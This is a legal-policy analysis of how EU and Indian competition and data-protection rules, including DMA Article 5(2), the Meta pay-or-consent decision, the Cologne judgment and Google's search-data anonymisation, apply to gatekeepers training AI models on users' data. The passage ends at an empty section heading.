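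The CCI had postponed users' choice over advertising until the ban ended, so removing the ban made it unclear whether they had any choice. The CCI asked the tribunal to clarify. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, the tribunal answered on 15 December 2025 that the rules on choice and transparency apply to sharing for all non-WhatsApp purposes, including advertising. WhatsApp had three months to comply.

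WhatsApp and Meta appealed to India's Supreme Court against the penalty, and the CCI appealed to restore the ban. At a hearing on 3 February 2026 the judges called the privacy policy a "decent way" of stealing users' data and threatened to dismiss the companies' appeal unless they undertook not to share the data, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*. On 23 February the companies gave a weaker undertaking, promising to comply with the tribunal's directions by 16 March, and withdrew their requests to suspend those directions. The court dismissed the requests, ordered WhatsApp to file a sworn statement of compliance with the CCI and left the main appeals pending, as The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC* reported.

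### Whether the three texts cover AI training

The Facebook order has two limits that matter for AI training. It mainly concerns combining outside data with Facebook data by assigning them to user accounts, and the authority's summary says it applies to combination "for purposes related to the social network". Training a model to rank the Facebook feed serves such a purpose, but training a chatbot that Meta offers as a separate app probably does not. The press release is broader in one respect, because it requires data to stay with the service that collected them if the user refuses consent. Under that wording, even training on data without account numbers might count as processing "in combination with Facebook data".

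The authority's description of Google's commitments includes neither limit. The phrase "processing of their data across services" naturally describes putting emails and map searches into one training set. Because consent has to be specific, a user who agreed to let Google combine data for personal recommendations would probably not have agreed to training.

The Indian rules apply when data collected on WhatsApp go to another Meta company or product, even if Meta doesn't combine them with other data. The five-year ban never covered training because it was only about advertising, but the rule on other purposes would apply if Meta trained a general-purpose model on WhatsApp data. Meta could reply that the model also answers questions inside WhatsApp and so helps to provide the service, but that argument is weak if Meta uses the same weights in its other products.

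The table applies the three texts to four kinds of training. For India, it assumes that the data come from WhatsApp and that the tribunal's version of the rules stands.

| Training | Facebook order | Google commitments | Indian rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records from two services, joined account by account, train the model that ranks the social network's feed | Consent needed | Consent needed | User choice needed |
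| The same records, without account numbers, train a separate chatbot | Probably outside | Consent probably needed | User choice needed |
| One service's data alone train another service's model | Probably outside | Consent probably needed | User choice needed |
| A service's data train a model for that service only | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The Indian rules have the widest reach of any in the table, but the "choice" they give users may be weaker than consent in Europe. If WhatsApp shares data by default and users have to find the settings tab to stop it, most of the data will still reach the training set.

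### How the authorities check compliance

To check Facebook's compliance, the Bundeskartellamt required new terms that users could enforce in court and a detailed technical plan. It also said it could run random checks on the data flowing from websites to Facebook by analysing the pages or recording their signals. It could impose fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover, or repeated penalty payments of up to 10 million euros each. In India, the CCI required a compliance report and the Supreme Court added a sworn statement. Anyone with a German account can inspect Google's choice screens.

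These checks work less well for training. A signal from a clinic's website to Facebook crosses the open internet, where an outsider can record it, but outsiders cannot see a company copy posts from one internal database to another and train a model on them. Even if the screens were perfect, a regulator would need the company's internal records to find out whether it had left out the data of people who refused. Meta's security exception makes this harder, because the company holds some combined data even on people who have refused, and only internal controls prevent other uses of those data.

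A time-limited ban is also weak if the company can keep the data. WhatsApp could have stored its data for the five years and then begun sharing them for advertising, limited only by users' choices. If an authority banned training in the same way, without requiring deletion, the company could train its next model on everything it had stored once the ban ended.

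## The Commission's 2025 decision against Meta and what valid consent requires

On 23 April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in its first decision enforcing Article 5(2) of the DMA (case DMA.100055, C(2025) 2091). The case concerned personalised advertising, not AI training, but the Commission had to decide what a gatekeeper must offer users before it can rely on their consent. A gatekeeper that needed consent for training would have to meet the same test.

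### Pay or consent

Meta turned to consent after losing its other options under the GDPR. In October 2023 the EDPB ordered a ban across the European Economic Area on Meta using its contract with users or its legitimate interests to justify behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their online activity. The General Court of the European Union upheld that order in December 2026 in *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). It found that Meta had not shown why less intrusive means would be inadequate, and that users could not reasonably have expected this use of their data without consent.

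In November 2023 Meta began offering Facebook and Instagram users in the EU only two options: agree to personalised advertising and pay nothing, or subscribe to a version without advertisements. The subscription cost 9.99 euros a month, or 12.99 on a phone, according to the legal scholar Barczentewicz in *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert*. In its first compliance report, Meta (2024) maintained that the EU's highest court had endorsed such subscriptions in case C-252/21.

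According to ITIF (2025), a think tank critical of the decision, a single "yes" covered data from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other core platform services, from separate services such as Dating, and from third parties.

The Commission opened proceedings in March 2024, less than three weeks after Meta's duties under the DMA took effect, and published the full decision in June 2025. According to the decision, as quoted by the competition-law blog Wavesblog (2025), each person who joins Facebook or Instagram receives "a dedicated, unique user identifier", and all the data tied to it form one account. Meta combines that account with the data in Meta Ads, its advertising service, and with reports from trackers on other companies' websites. In the Commission's example, advertisers can target a Facebook user in Spain who likes gardening pages based on that interest.

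This has the same structure as Marta's linked profile and fits the narrow reading of "combine" as joining data about one person. But the Commission was describing how Meta's system works, and had no reason to decide whether records about different people in one dataset also count as combined. At a public workshop in mid-2025, its officials said they were separately examining how data move between Meta's services to train and personalise AI, and whether this involves combining personal data.

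### Why a paid version was not an equivalent choice

The Commission held that Meta had neither offered a specific choice nor obtained valid consent. Macfarlanes explains in *Brussels vs Big Tech* that the Commission treated these as separate conditions, so valid consent alone would not have been enough.

Meta's paid version failed as an equivalent because its conditions of access were different. Subscribing costs about 120 euros a year and requires having an online payment method and entering its details, while consenting takes one click. Users were also used to paying nothing. Until 2019, Facebook's registration page carried the slogan "It's Free and Always Will Be". The Commission thought people would find it hard to put a price on a service they had never paid for.

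The DMA allows ads to be less relevant when that results directly from the missing data, but a monthly fee does not result directly from it. The Commission concluded that if Meta offers the personalised version free, the alternative must be "equivalently free of monetary charge". By the same logic, Meta could charge for both. Wavesblog asks whether Meta could then charge one euro for the personalised version and ten for the other. The Commission's reasoning about a free service does not settle this.

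Meta replied that Article 5(2) of the DMA, unlike some other articles, does not say "free of charge", and that it could not run a viable free service on non-personalised advertisements. The Commission pointed to Article 9(1), which lets it suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances threaten the viability of a gatekeeper's business in the EU. It wrote that the DMA otherwise "does not safeguard such business models from any constraint it mandates". Barczentewicz quotes this passage in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* and objects that it reduces gatekeepers to something like public utilities.

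### The dispute over free consent

The Commission also found that users could not consent freely. Those who refused had to pay for something that used to be free or leave the networks on which much of their social life took place, a loss it called "very substantial and potentially irreparable". It relied on the EDPB's April 2024 opinion on pay-or-consent offers by large online platforms (Opinion 08/2024). Zolna (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Art. 5(2) DMA*, summarises the opinion as recommending a third option that is free and has no behavioural advertising. Some Board members had voted against the opinion or expressed reservations, but the Commission said this did not diminish its value.

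Meta's main legal argument rests on the words "if necessary for an appropriate fee" in the C-252/21 judgment. Lamb (2025), Meta's legal vice president, argues in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* that the Commission ignored the judgment. The Commission replied that the judges had interpreted GDPR consent and had not addressed the specific choice the DMA requires. It added that even under the GDPR, a company must show that the fee is necessary. It also noted that the German text of the judgment uses *Entgelt*, or remuneration, which need not come from users.

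Barczentewicz calls the Commission's separation of the two conditions strained, because data protection authorities already interpret consent as requiring a real choice. He suspects the Commission separated them to get around the judgment. But the wording of Article 5(2) supports the Commission, since it requires both the specific choice and consent.

The two sides also disagree about what users want. Before the launch, Meta predicted that fewer than 1% would subscribe, and the actual figure was close to that. The Commission took this as proof that Meta knew the fee would keep people from refusing. Barczentewicz takes it as proof that Europeans are content with social media funded by personalised advertising, since people have many interests they would not spend money on. The figure is compatible with either view. But far more users refuse at some gatekeepers where refusing is free, which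 suggests that the fee explains much of Meta's low refusal rate, although the companies and their consent screens differ. Barczentewicz could still reply, perhaps correctly, that these people would pay almost nothing for privacy, but Article 5(2) does not make the right to refuse depend on how much they would pay.

His complaint about economics is stronger. The Commission accepted that behavioural advertising may benefit some users and businesses, but it treated those benefits as irrelevant to its legal analysis and did not examine what small advertisers might lose. Zolna, who is more sympathetic to the rule, also finds that the decision lacks serious economic arguments. He adds that the Commission neglected the question of how finely consent should be divided.

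### Meta's changes since the decision

The fine was about 1.3% of the possible maximum of 15.2 billion euros. The Commission treated the difficulty of complying with both the DMA and the GDPR as a mitigating factor. In a statement by Meta (2025), Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, called the decision in effect a "multi-billion-dollar tariff".

The decision covers only March to November 2024, because Meta changed its offer that November. It cut the subscription price by about 40% and added a free option with "less personalized ads", some of which users could not skip. Meta still targeted these ads using people's age, gender, location and device, how they engaged with ads and what they were viewing. To get this option, people had to choose the free service first and then switch from the fully personalised version, which Meta had preselected.

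Meta revised the offer again in June 2025, but within weeks the Commission warned that the offer needed further work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). Meta could have faced periodic fines for continued non-compliance. In December the European Commission (2025) acknowledged Meta's undertaking to give users an effective choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for less personalised advertising. Meta began showing the new screens in January 2026.

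BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, criticised the January version, and an open letter from Check My Ads (2026) asked for all three options on the first screen and a version that uses no personal data. Meta (2026) reported in March that it had appealed against the decision and that the Commission had "compelled" it to change how it presents the choice. The appeal still appears to be pending. The General Court's ruling of December 2026 concerned the EDPB's order under the GDPR, so the EU courts have yet to rule on the meaning of the specific choice.

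### An equivalent service for people who refuse training

Suppose Ostrand, the gatekeeper with a listed social network and an unlisted chatbot, asks Marta for permission to train the chatbot's model on her posts and conversations together. In the Meta case, the Commission allowed the two versions of a service to differ only in the amount of personal data used. The user's experience, performance and conditions of access had to match. Ostrand can meet this test with almost no effort, since users get the same chatbot whether or not they consent.

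The words "less personalised" hardly fit this case, because training on pooled records does not personalise the service for Marta. The Commission would probably not count that against Ostrand and would ask only whether refusing had left her worse off.

Refusing would cost her money if Ostrand offered the chatbot free to people who consented to training and charged everyone else ten euros a month. That is the same kind of choice Meta offered in 2023, and it should fail for the same reasons. A lower daily message limit for people who refuse would very likely fail too, because a model does not need a person's old posts to answer more of their questions.

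Ostrand would also find a fee harder to defend than Meta did. A user who refuses personalised advertising brings in less money from then on. If ten million people contribute posts and Marta refuses, Ostrand loses about one ten-millionth of its contributors, and her conversations cost the same to run whether she agrees or not. Ostrand could answer that free users provide training data in exchange for the chatbot. It would then have to explain why it could not cover the cost with a subscription or advertisements that apply to everyone alike.

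Refusing training gives Marta little in return, however. When she refuses personalised advertising, she should stop seeing advertisements for knee braces. When she refuses training, nothing she can observe changes, and the model still gives her the same advice about her knee. She does gain some protection, because the model cannot memorise a message that was never in the training set, and nobody preparing the data can read it there. That protection matters much more for the message naming her manager than for a comment on a recipe.

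A person who agrees to AI training gives up little that they can see and gets almost no benefit from their own contribution. Because neither choice makes much visible difference to them, many people's answers will probably depend on the layout of the screen. The Commission's objection to Meta's preselected option in the second step therefore matters even more for AI training.

### What detriment would make consent invalid

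The harm the Commission identified in the Meta case came from losing a social network, and people cannot easily move their friends to another one. By contrast, if Ostrand shut Marta out of its chatbot for refusing to let it train on her conversations, she could switch to a competitor in a few minutes and would lose mainly her saved conversations. She might therefore be able to consent freely to that training even if Ostrand's chatbot were popular.

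But Ostrand also wants to train on her posts. If it made consent to training a condition of using the social network, she would face the same loss as a Meta user, whatever the posts were used for. How serious the detriment is depends on the service a person could lose, so an established company with a social network has less room to press for consent than a newcomer with only a chatbot.

Milder penalties for refusing are harder to judge. If people can refuse training only by giving up their saved history, they lose more with every year of use, and no authority has said how large that loss must be to make consent invalid. The DMA's requirement of a specific choice probably rules out such a penalty for gatekeepers, but other developers are bound only by the GDPR's standard of free consent, and the EDPB's opinion on pay-or-consent offers is about large online platforms.

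A different problem is the Commission's requirement, set out for Meta, that consent cover all the relevant data a company combines. An advertising profile is mostly about the person who clicked "agree", but training records are often about other people as well. Marta's message to her manager contains the manager's name, and her consent does not cover the manager. The German law professor Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that Meta's privacy policy on AI training extends to messages that others send to its AI. If someone has Meta's AI transcribe a voice message, the sender may not know. Ostrand could ask every user for consent and still have no permission from many of the people in its data. It would need another GDPR ground for them or a filter that removes them, and masking tools miss some names.

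### Withdrawing consent after training

Under the DMA's recitals, withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, and the Commission cited this when it opened the Meta case in *Commission decision opening proceedings pursuant to Article 20(1)* (2024). This works reasonably well for advertising, because Meta can stop merging a person's records and the next advertisement no longer depends on them.

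Suppose Marta agrees to training in December, Ostrand trains a model in January and releases it in March, and she withdraws her consent in April. Ostrand has to leave her records out of all later training. But under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the January run remains lawful, and the released weights stay in use with whatever influence her posts had on them. If Ostrand makes its next model by training these weights further, some of that influence carries over.

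Meta's objection form has the same limit. According to Pesch, people can object only to future use of their data for AI training, and in June 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to data protection authorities that there was no effective right to be forgotten. Meta's legal basis for this training is legitimate interests, so objecting is legally different from withdrawing consent. In both cases, though, Meta cannot simply delete one person's records from a finished model.

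The GDPR's wording does not rule out consent to training, even though withdrawing that consent undoes only part of what it allowed. The regulation requires that withdrawal be easy and that further processing stop, and other lawful uses are just as hard to reverse, such as a printed brochure with a customer's photograph. Ostrand can probably ask for consent, provided it tells people beforehand that withdrawing will not affect models it has already trained. Without that warning, users would not know the main way in which this consent differs from consent to advertising, and it would be hard to call the consent informed.

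This view assumes that running the released model is not a further use of Marta's data. If the weights still contain personal data about her, each day of use might need its own legal ground, and withdrawing her consent would remove that ground.

A company can make withdrawing consent more effective. Ostrand could wait sixty days before training on new records, so that the records of anyone who withdrew in that time would never be used. It could also use data from its other services only for fine-tuning, which needs far less data and computing than pretraining. If it saved a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning, it could repeat the fine-tuning every few months without the records of people who had since withdrawn, and retire the older version. Each repeat would cost a small fraction of a full training run, but Ostrand would have to give up pretraining on those records, which could make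 use of far more of them.

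## Facebook and Instagram posts in one training set: the Cologne judgment of 2025

A gatekeeper has to meet the Commission's standard for consent only if Article 5(2) of the DMA covers its conduct. On 23 May 2025, a month after the Commission fined Meta, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne allowed the company to train its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts without first asking the people who wrote them (case 15 UKl 2/25). In the court's view, putting posts from two services into one training set does not "combine" them in the sense of Article 5(2)(b).

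### Meta's plan and the two claims

The claimant was Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which has published the judgment. According to the judgment, Meta informed the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, of its plans in March 2024. In June it told users that training would begin on 26 June, but postponed it after the Irish regulator and the consumer organisation raised concerns. The regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted in December, and Meta revised its plan. Meta also sent users new notices, simplified its objection form and gave people more time to respond, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI*.

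On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. It intended to use "first-party data", which was material that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram since opening their accounts, and "flywheel data", which came from adults' interactions with Meta's AI. The first-party data included profile pictures, comments, activity in public groups, Marketplace reviews, and photos, videos and audio with their metadata. Meta said it would remove some identifying details from this data before training, but both sides accepted that this would not make it anonymous.

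Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied on 12 May for an injunction covering only the first-party data. It mainly asked the court to forbid Meta from training AI on personal data from the two networks on the basis of legitimate interests. If that failed, it wanted Meta barred from combining personal data from Facebook with personal data from Instagram for AI development without valid consent. Each breach of an injunction could have cost Meta up to 250,000 euros.

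The court heard the case for six hours on 22 May and rejected both claims the next day. Meta began training on 27 May, the day the written judgment came out.

Meta lost one argument, that a consumer organisation could not sue over the DMA. The judges disagreed because EU lawmakers put the DMA on the list of laws that such organisations can enforce in court on behalf of consumers. They also found nothing that would oblige the organisation to leave the matter to the Commission. Consumer groups in Germany can therefore sue over Article 5(2) without waiting for the Commission to act. The judges left open whether an individual user could do the same.

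### Linking one person's data

Nobody disputed that Meta is a gatekeeper or that Facebook and Instagram are core platform services. The case under the DMA depended on the meaning of "combine", which neither the DMA nor the GDPR defines.

The judges held that a gatekeeper combines data when it deliberately links a user's personal data from one core platform service with the same user's personal data from another. They found no such link in Meta's plan. Meta would put partly de-identified fragments from both networks into one unstructured set, which the judges called a "data silo", without assigning the fragments to anyone.

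Suppose Marta posts a photo of herself on crutches on Instagram and asks on Facebook whether anyone knows a good physiotherapist. If Meta matched her two accounts and wrote both posts into one training document, it would be combining her data. It would not be combining her data if it added the posts separately to a set with billions of others, even if her name appeared in both and a reader could easily connect them. The test depends on what the company sets out to do with the records, not on what someone else could work out from them.

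The judges acknowledged that this reading was open to dispute. They cited two German legal scholars, Hacker and Wielsch, who had written that joining datasets from several platform services to train better AI counts as combination. They also conceded the main argument for that view, which is that recital 36 of the DMA targets the advantage gatekeepers gain by accumulating data, and that training on two networks at once exploits that advantage. The judges added that the English word "combining" fits either reading, since it can mean gathering many people's data in one dataset or joining the data of one person.

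The judges nevertheless preferred the narrow reading, partly because Article 5 has no general clause, only an exhaustive list of practices, so that the Commission can enforce it easily and companies know where they stand. They reasoned that a practice may run against the purpose of the article without being on the list. This is true but does little to support the narrow reading, because "combining" is on the list and the dispute was about what the word covers. Pesch, the law professor who criticised Meta's privacy policy, makes the same objection. She argues that the judges' point is a good reason not to extend a rule beyond its wording, but that they used it to give a rule less scope than its wording does. They could have answered that the wording is open, and that a company facing a fine of up to 10% of its turnover should get the benefit of the doubt, but they mentioned legal certainty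 without developing the argument.

The court also agreed with Meta that lawmakers had not had AI training in mind. That is very likely right, but it proves little, because the DMA refers to combining data in general terms. Pesch also points out that lawmakers wanted to keep gatekeepers from using large stores of personal data as a barrier to newcomers, whatever technique the gatekeepers used.

The origin of the rule gives the judges firmer support. Points (a) and (b) go back to the German Facebook case, which was about profiles attached to user accounts, and the judges concluded that point (b) protects people against such profiles. The judgment does not address the German authority's other concern, the disadvantage to competitors.

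The main argument against applying point (b) to pooled training concerns consent. Article 5(2) lifts the ban when the gatekeeper has offered "the end user" a specific choice and that user has agreed. One person's consent can be enough if all the combined data are theirs. If point (b) covered pooled training, one user's consent would not lift the ban, because Meta would be combining that user's Facebook posts with the Instagram posts of millions of other people.

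The court's reading of the singular is fair, but others are possible. Meta could ask each user for consent, as it already does for advertising, and build the training set from the posts of those who agreed. Each consent would then cover one person's posts. The judges might have found a stronger argument in the recitals, which require the gatekeeper to offer a "less personalised" but equivalent alternative. That requirement makes obvious sense if combining data personalises a service, but little sense if the data only go into a training set.

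Finally, the judges quoted a passage from the Commission's April decision against Meta in which "combining" refers to combining data about the same person. They admitted that the passage does not show whether the Commission thought this was the term's only meaning, a question the advertising case had not raised.

Judged on point (b) alone, the result is defensible. It also avoids the literal reading, under which a gatekeeper would need consent to mix its users' posts with ordinary web text. But the ban then doesn't cover the use of data that benefits most from quantity. A gatekeeper needs consent to join the records of a thousand people across two services, but not to pool the records of a hundred million.

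### A ruling in summary proceedings

Because the judges were deciding on an injunction, they assessed the law only provisionally and needed to find only that the facts were more likely than not true. They noted that they could neither refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice nor ask the Commission for an opinion, which national courts may do under Article 39 of the DMA. The judgment is final, but the parties can still bring separate main proceedings, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

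The judges had also seen very little of the Commission's decision. Pesch spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the claimant's side. By their account, the DMA took up three of the six hours. Meta's representatives said that the decision, which the Commission had not yet published, ruled out a breach, but they refused to hand it over, citing business secrets. Their claim was important because a national court may not contradict a Commission decision. The judges suggested that Meta wait two or three months or begin with data from one network. Meta rejected both suggestions and said that training on one network alone was impossible. When the judges insisted on seeing the decision, Meta emailed an excerpt of less than two pages. After reading it, the judges announced that the plan would clearly breach the ban on combining data.

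The judges ruled the other way the next day. Pesch grants that judges may change their minds after a hearing. The three-page official minutes do not record the discussion, so the account depends on her two sources, who agreed with each other. If the sources are right, the judges changed their view within a day, and their ruling is hardly a secure basis for other cases.

Commercial lawyers have been more positive. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that advises many large companies, writes that the court "convincingly dismissed" the application. *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*, by Wojtas and Mecklenburg, presents the dispute as one about Article 5(2)(b), but its title is broader than the ruling, because the judges decided nothing about the rest of Article 5(2). According to the case-law database IPRspr, eight German law journals printed the judgment with its reasons,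 so other courts will probably come across it.

### The GDPR half of the judgment

The judges accepted legitimate interests as the legal ground for the training under the GDPR. Meta wanted an assistant adapted to regional habits that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday or draft a text, and the judges doubted that synthetic data, anonymised data or the flywheel data alone would do as well. They thought users had to expect such training only for posts published from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. For older posts they relied on users' right to object, which could be exercised for about six weeks before training began, and on the option of making posts non-public. People who appear in somebody else's posts can do neither, but the judges considered the danger to any one of them small. The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as health details, unless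 an exception applies. The judges held that where a company is not aiming at such data, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed, but they said a court in main proceedings would have to consider referring this point to the Court of Justice. Pesch objects that the GDPR does not allow sensitive data to be processed on the basis of legitimate interests.

The judgment also ended the most serious attempt by a regulator to stop the training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened urgent proceedings to keep Meta from training on German users' data for at least three more months, and had given Meta until 26 May to reply, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), which relied on press reports. He dropped the plan after the ruling to keep the European position consistent. His office then told users that they could still object without giving reasons,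 but that an objection would not affect the use of their data between 27 May and the day they objected, according to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

### The cross-use argument

The Cologne judges noted in a single sentence that Verbraucherzentrale NRW had not relied on point (c), the ban on cross-use. That ban also applies between two listed services, such as Facebook and Instagram.

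The argument would have been that Meta needed Marta's consent because it used her Facebook posts in Instagram, which it provides separately from Facebook. Her posts are personal data from a listed service, and they are still personal data when they enter the training set, as Meta accepted. Meta uses them to train a model, which it then builds into its other services, including Instagram.

Most of the Cologne reasoning would not help Meta against this cross-use claim. Cross-use does not require a link between two records, so it does not matter that nobody matched Marta's accounts. The closed list now helps the claimant, because cross-use is a separate item on it. The judges traced points (a) and (b) to the Facebook case and did not mention (c). Consent is not an obstacle either, since Marta can agree by herself to Meta using her own Facebook posts elsewhere.

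The Hamburg commissioner told the judges that AI that only improves an existing service differs fundamentally from a self-standing model open to everyone, and that Meta was building the second kind. He was discussing what users could expect under the GDPR, and the judges agreed with him that this use went far beyond ordinary product improvement. A future claimant could quote this passage of the judgment to show that the posts had left the service where people wrote them.

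In a 2024 answer to parliament, published on the official site Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government said that Meta may neither combine personal data from its core platform services without consent nor use them in its separate services. It added that training AI models on such data could conceivably fall under the DMA, though it had no power to decide the question.

Meta's main defence would rest on the word "in", as in the Ostrand example. It would argue that the posts were used in a training run, whereas Instagram uses the resulting model weights. The drafting of Article 5(2) gives this some support. Point (a) bans processing "for the purpose of" providing advertising services, which plainly includes preparatory work, but point (c) covers only the use of data *in* other services. Lawmakers could have repeated the phrase from point (a) if they had wanted to cover the development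 of those services as well.

The Commission and the EDPB have since made this defence harder by listing "service development" among the purposes of cross-use in their draft guidelines. They published the draft five months after the Cologne ruling, so the judges could not have considered it. A court hearing the same case today could consider the draft but would not be bound by it.

A second defence is that the assistant is part of each network, so no data leaves the service. This works for a model that learns from Facebook and runs only there, but not for one that also runs in Instagram, because the two are separate core platform services. The Court of Justice observed in the Facebook case that people can use one without the other. By Pesch's account, the Cologne judges thought that starting with one network's data might solve the problem. It would have done so under point (b), but not under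 point (c) if the model trained on Facebook posts then answered questions in Instagram.

Meta might also point out that the posts were public. The Cologne judges gave this considerable weight under the GDPR, because strangers could already read the posts and find them through search engines. But Article 5(2) has no exception for public data, and public posts are not equally available to everyone. The judges observed that outsiders cannot readily scrape user accounts in bulk, which Meta's terms of use are meant to prevent, so a rival chatbot developer who can read Marta's post could not easily collect a billion like it.

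The objection most likely to trouble a court is that the claim is too broad. If training counts as use, Meta would need consent before it could run on Instagram a translation tool that had learned from Facebook comments. The same would be true of many small programs that large companies move from one product to another. Some would be exempt, either because a law requires the company to detect fraud across its services, for example, or because two services are so closely connected that the exception for services provided together applies. A translation tool would probably not be exempt. One can reply that this is the purpose of the rule, because a company without Facebook cannot train on Facebook comments. A judge could still hesitate to base such a broad requirement on a two-letter word.

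Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so that other companies can download and run them. If it did only that, it might not be providing a separate "service", and point (c) might not apply. That would be odd, because a gatekeeper would need consent to put a model into its own app but not to publish the model for anyone to use. Meta does both, so it would not avoid point (c) on this ground.

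The cross-use claim is stronger than the combination claim that Verbraucherzentrale NRW lost, because it does not depend on whether one person's records from the two services are brought together. Its weakness is that no court has yet decided whether using a model counts as using the data it was trained on. A related question is whether the weights still contain personal data, but a claimant could win on cross-use without answering it, because the training run itself uses the posts.

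### Amsterdam and Schleswig

A month after the Cologne ruling, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to leave one man's data alone. He had objected to Meta combining his Facebook or Instagram data with data from its other services, including for AI training, and argued that the DMA required Meta to get his permission. Meta's opt-out required logging in to a Meta service under terms he refused to accept. In April 2025 he objected by email instead and got an error message, according to *User v. Meta Platforms*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

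On 19 June 2025 the court prohibited Meta from using his data until it had decided the main case. It considered the matter urgent because Meta could not undo the merging of the data afterwards. It also found his objection clear enough, and did not understand why Meta would not respect it when the company had told the Dutch data protection authority that it would honour users' objections. According to the companion entry, Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*, the court did not rule on the DMA. The order therefore does not contradict the Cologne judgment. It protects a person who had objected, and the Cologne judges also assumed that Meta would respect objections. The cases differed more in what the courts were asked to stop. Leaving out one man's posts is almost no burden on Meta, whereas Verbraucherzentrale NRW wanted the whole German training run to wait for consent.

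The Dutch foundation SOMI, which had the same lawyers as Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought the third case. On 27 June 2025 it applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein for an order against the training, which had been running for a month. On 12 August the judges dismissed the application as inadmissible, without ruling on its merits. They said SOMI had known of Meta's plans since the announcement of 14 April and had waited too long for the matter to be urgent.

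Pesch finds this hard to accept. The Cologne case concerned training that Meta was planning, while SOMI's concerned training already under way, so in her view SOMI could not have missed the deadline for a case that did not yet exist. She adds that Meta's plans were vague in April and became clearer only at the Cologne hearing. The plans were still not entirely clear in August. Meta's privacy policy listed information from partners among the data it uses to develop AI, but in Schleswig Meta said that it did not train Llama, its language model at the time, on such data because they were useless for that.

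The timeline is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a training run in Germany. Meta started training only six weeks after announcing it. Verbraucherzentrale NRW went to court four weeks after the announcement and got a provisional answer based on two pages of a confidential decision. SOMI took more than ten weeks to go to court and got no provisional answer. A developer that announced its plans later or in less detail would leave even less time.

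Main proceedings are therefore the natural place to settle the open questions. The privacy group noyb said in May 2025 that it was considering a European class action against Meta, and a court hearing such a case could ask the Court of Justice about both pooled data and cross-use in the same case. The answer would take a while. In the German Facebook case, the ruling came more than two years after the referral, which is enough time for a developer to train several models.

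## Google's shared search data and when aggregated data stops being personal

Under the Cologne test, a gatekeeper may train on pooled data without consent, but the pooled records are still personal data, and the dispute over cross-use remains open. A gatekeeper could avoid both problems by anonymizing the records first, because Article 5(2) of the DMA covers only personal data. For example, a table showing how many people searched for knee pain last week can move from a search engine to a chatbot without consent, if the table really is anonymous.

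In 2026 the European Commission had to work out in detail what "anonymous" requires, under a different duty in the DMA. Article 6(11) makes a gatekeeper with a search engine, currently Google, give competing search engines access to data on what people search for, see and click. The gatekeeper must first anonymise any personal data in it. In a critical commentary, *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) called the Commission's draft the first concrete illustration of how it approaches anonymisation.

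### Two ways to strip a search log

Search engines learn from their users' behaviour. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines, a privacy specialist whom the Commission paid to advise it on the case, gives an example from his own searches. He typed "grand prix", clicked on nothing, and then typed "grand prix attack", a chess opening. Google could conclude that some people who search for "grand prix" do not mean motor racing.

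Google began offering competitors a search dataset in March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This rule and a second threshold removed 90 to 100% of distinct queries and 30 to 40% of total search volume, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026), a trade-press reading of the Commission's decision. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) puts the losses at more than 99% and 42%. The loss is much larger for distinct queries than for search volume because a query that a million people type counts as only one distinct query. One company bought a licence, for a small sample.

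On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings, in which it spells out how a gatekeeper must comply with a duty but does not impose a fine. It published draft measures on 16 April and adopted its final decision on 16 July.

Under the decision, Google must process each day's searches before sharing them. It removes account numbers, IP addresses and exact times, keeping only the day, so that a user's search on Monday can no longer be linked to the same user's search on Thursday. It then splits each query into names, addresses, numbers and single words, and deletes the query if any of these elements is rare, meaning that about 50 or fewer signed-in users have searched for it in 13 months. "Knee pain on stairs" stays in because all four words are common, even if nobody else has ever typed them together, but Google deletes a query that contains a surgeon's unusual surname.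 It also deletes very long queries. For English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.

Next, Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants, and the device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language that day. If they do not, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. Privacy researchers call this k-anonymity, meaning that each person is in a group of at least *k* people who look the same. In the April draft, *k* was 50. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Desfontaines puts that minimum at 25,000.

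The 50-user rule removes only 10 to 20% of distinct queries because it tests each element of a query instead of the whole text. Rare combinations of common words therefore stay in the data. Google objected that such combinations can identify people, which is sometimes true. For example, "left-handed cello teacher Ghent knee operation" contains no rare word, but few people could have typed it about themselves.

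Contracts are meant to deal with the remaining risk. A competitor must keep the data separate from its other systems, delete it after 13 months, and not link it to other datasets or try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check compliance before the competitor gets access and at least once a year afterwards. Chatbots with a search function qualify, but their developers may use the data only to improve the search component, not to train a general-purpose model.

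### The data protection board and the two-hour attack

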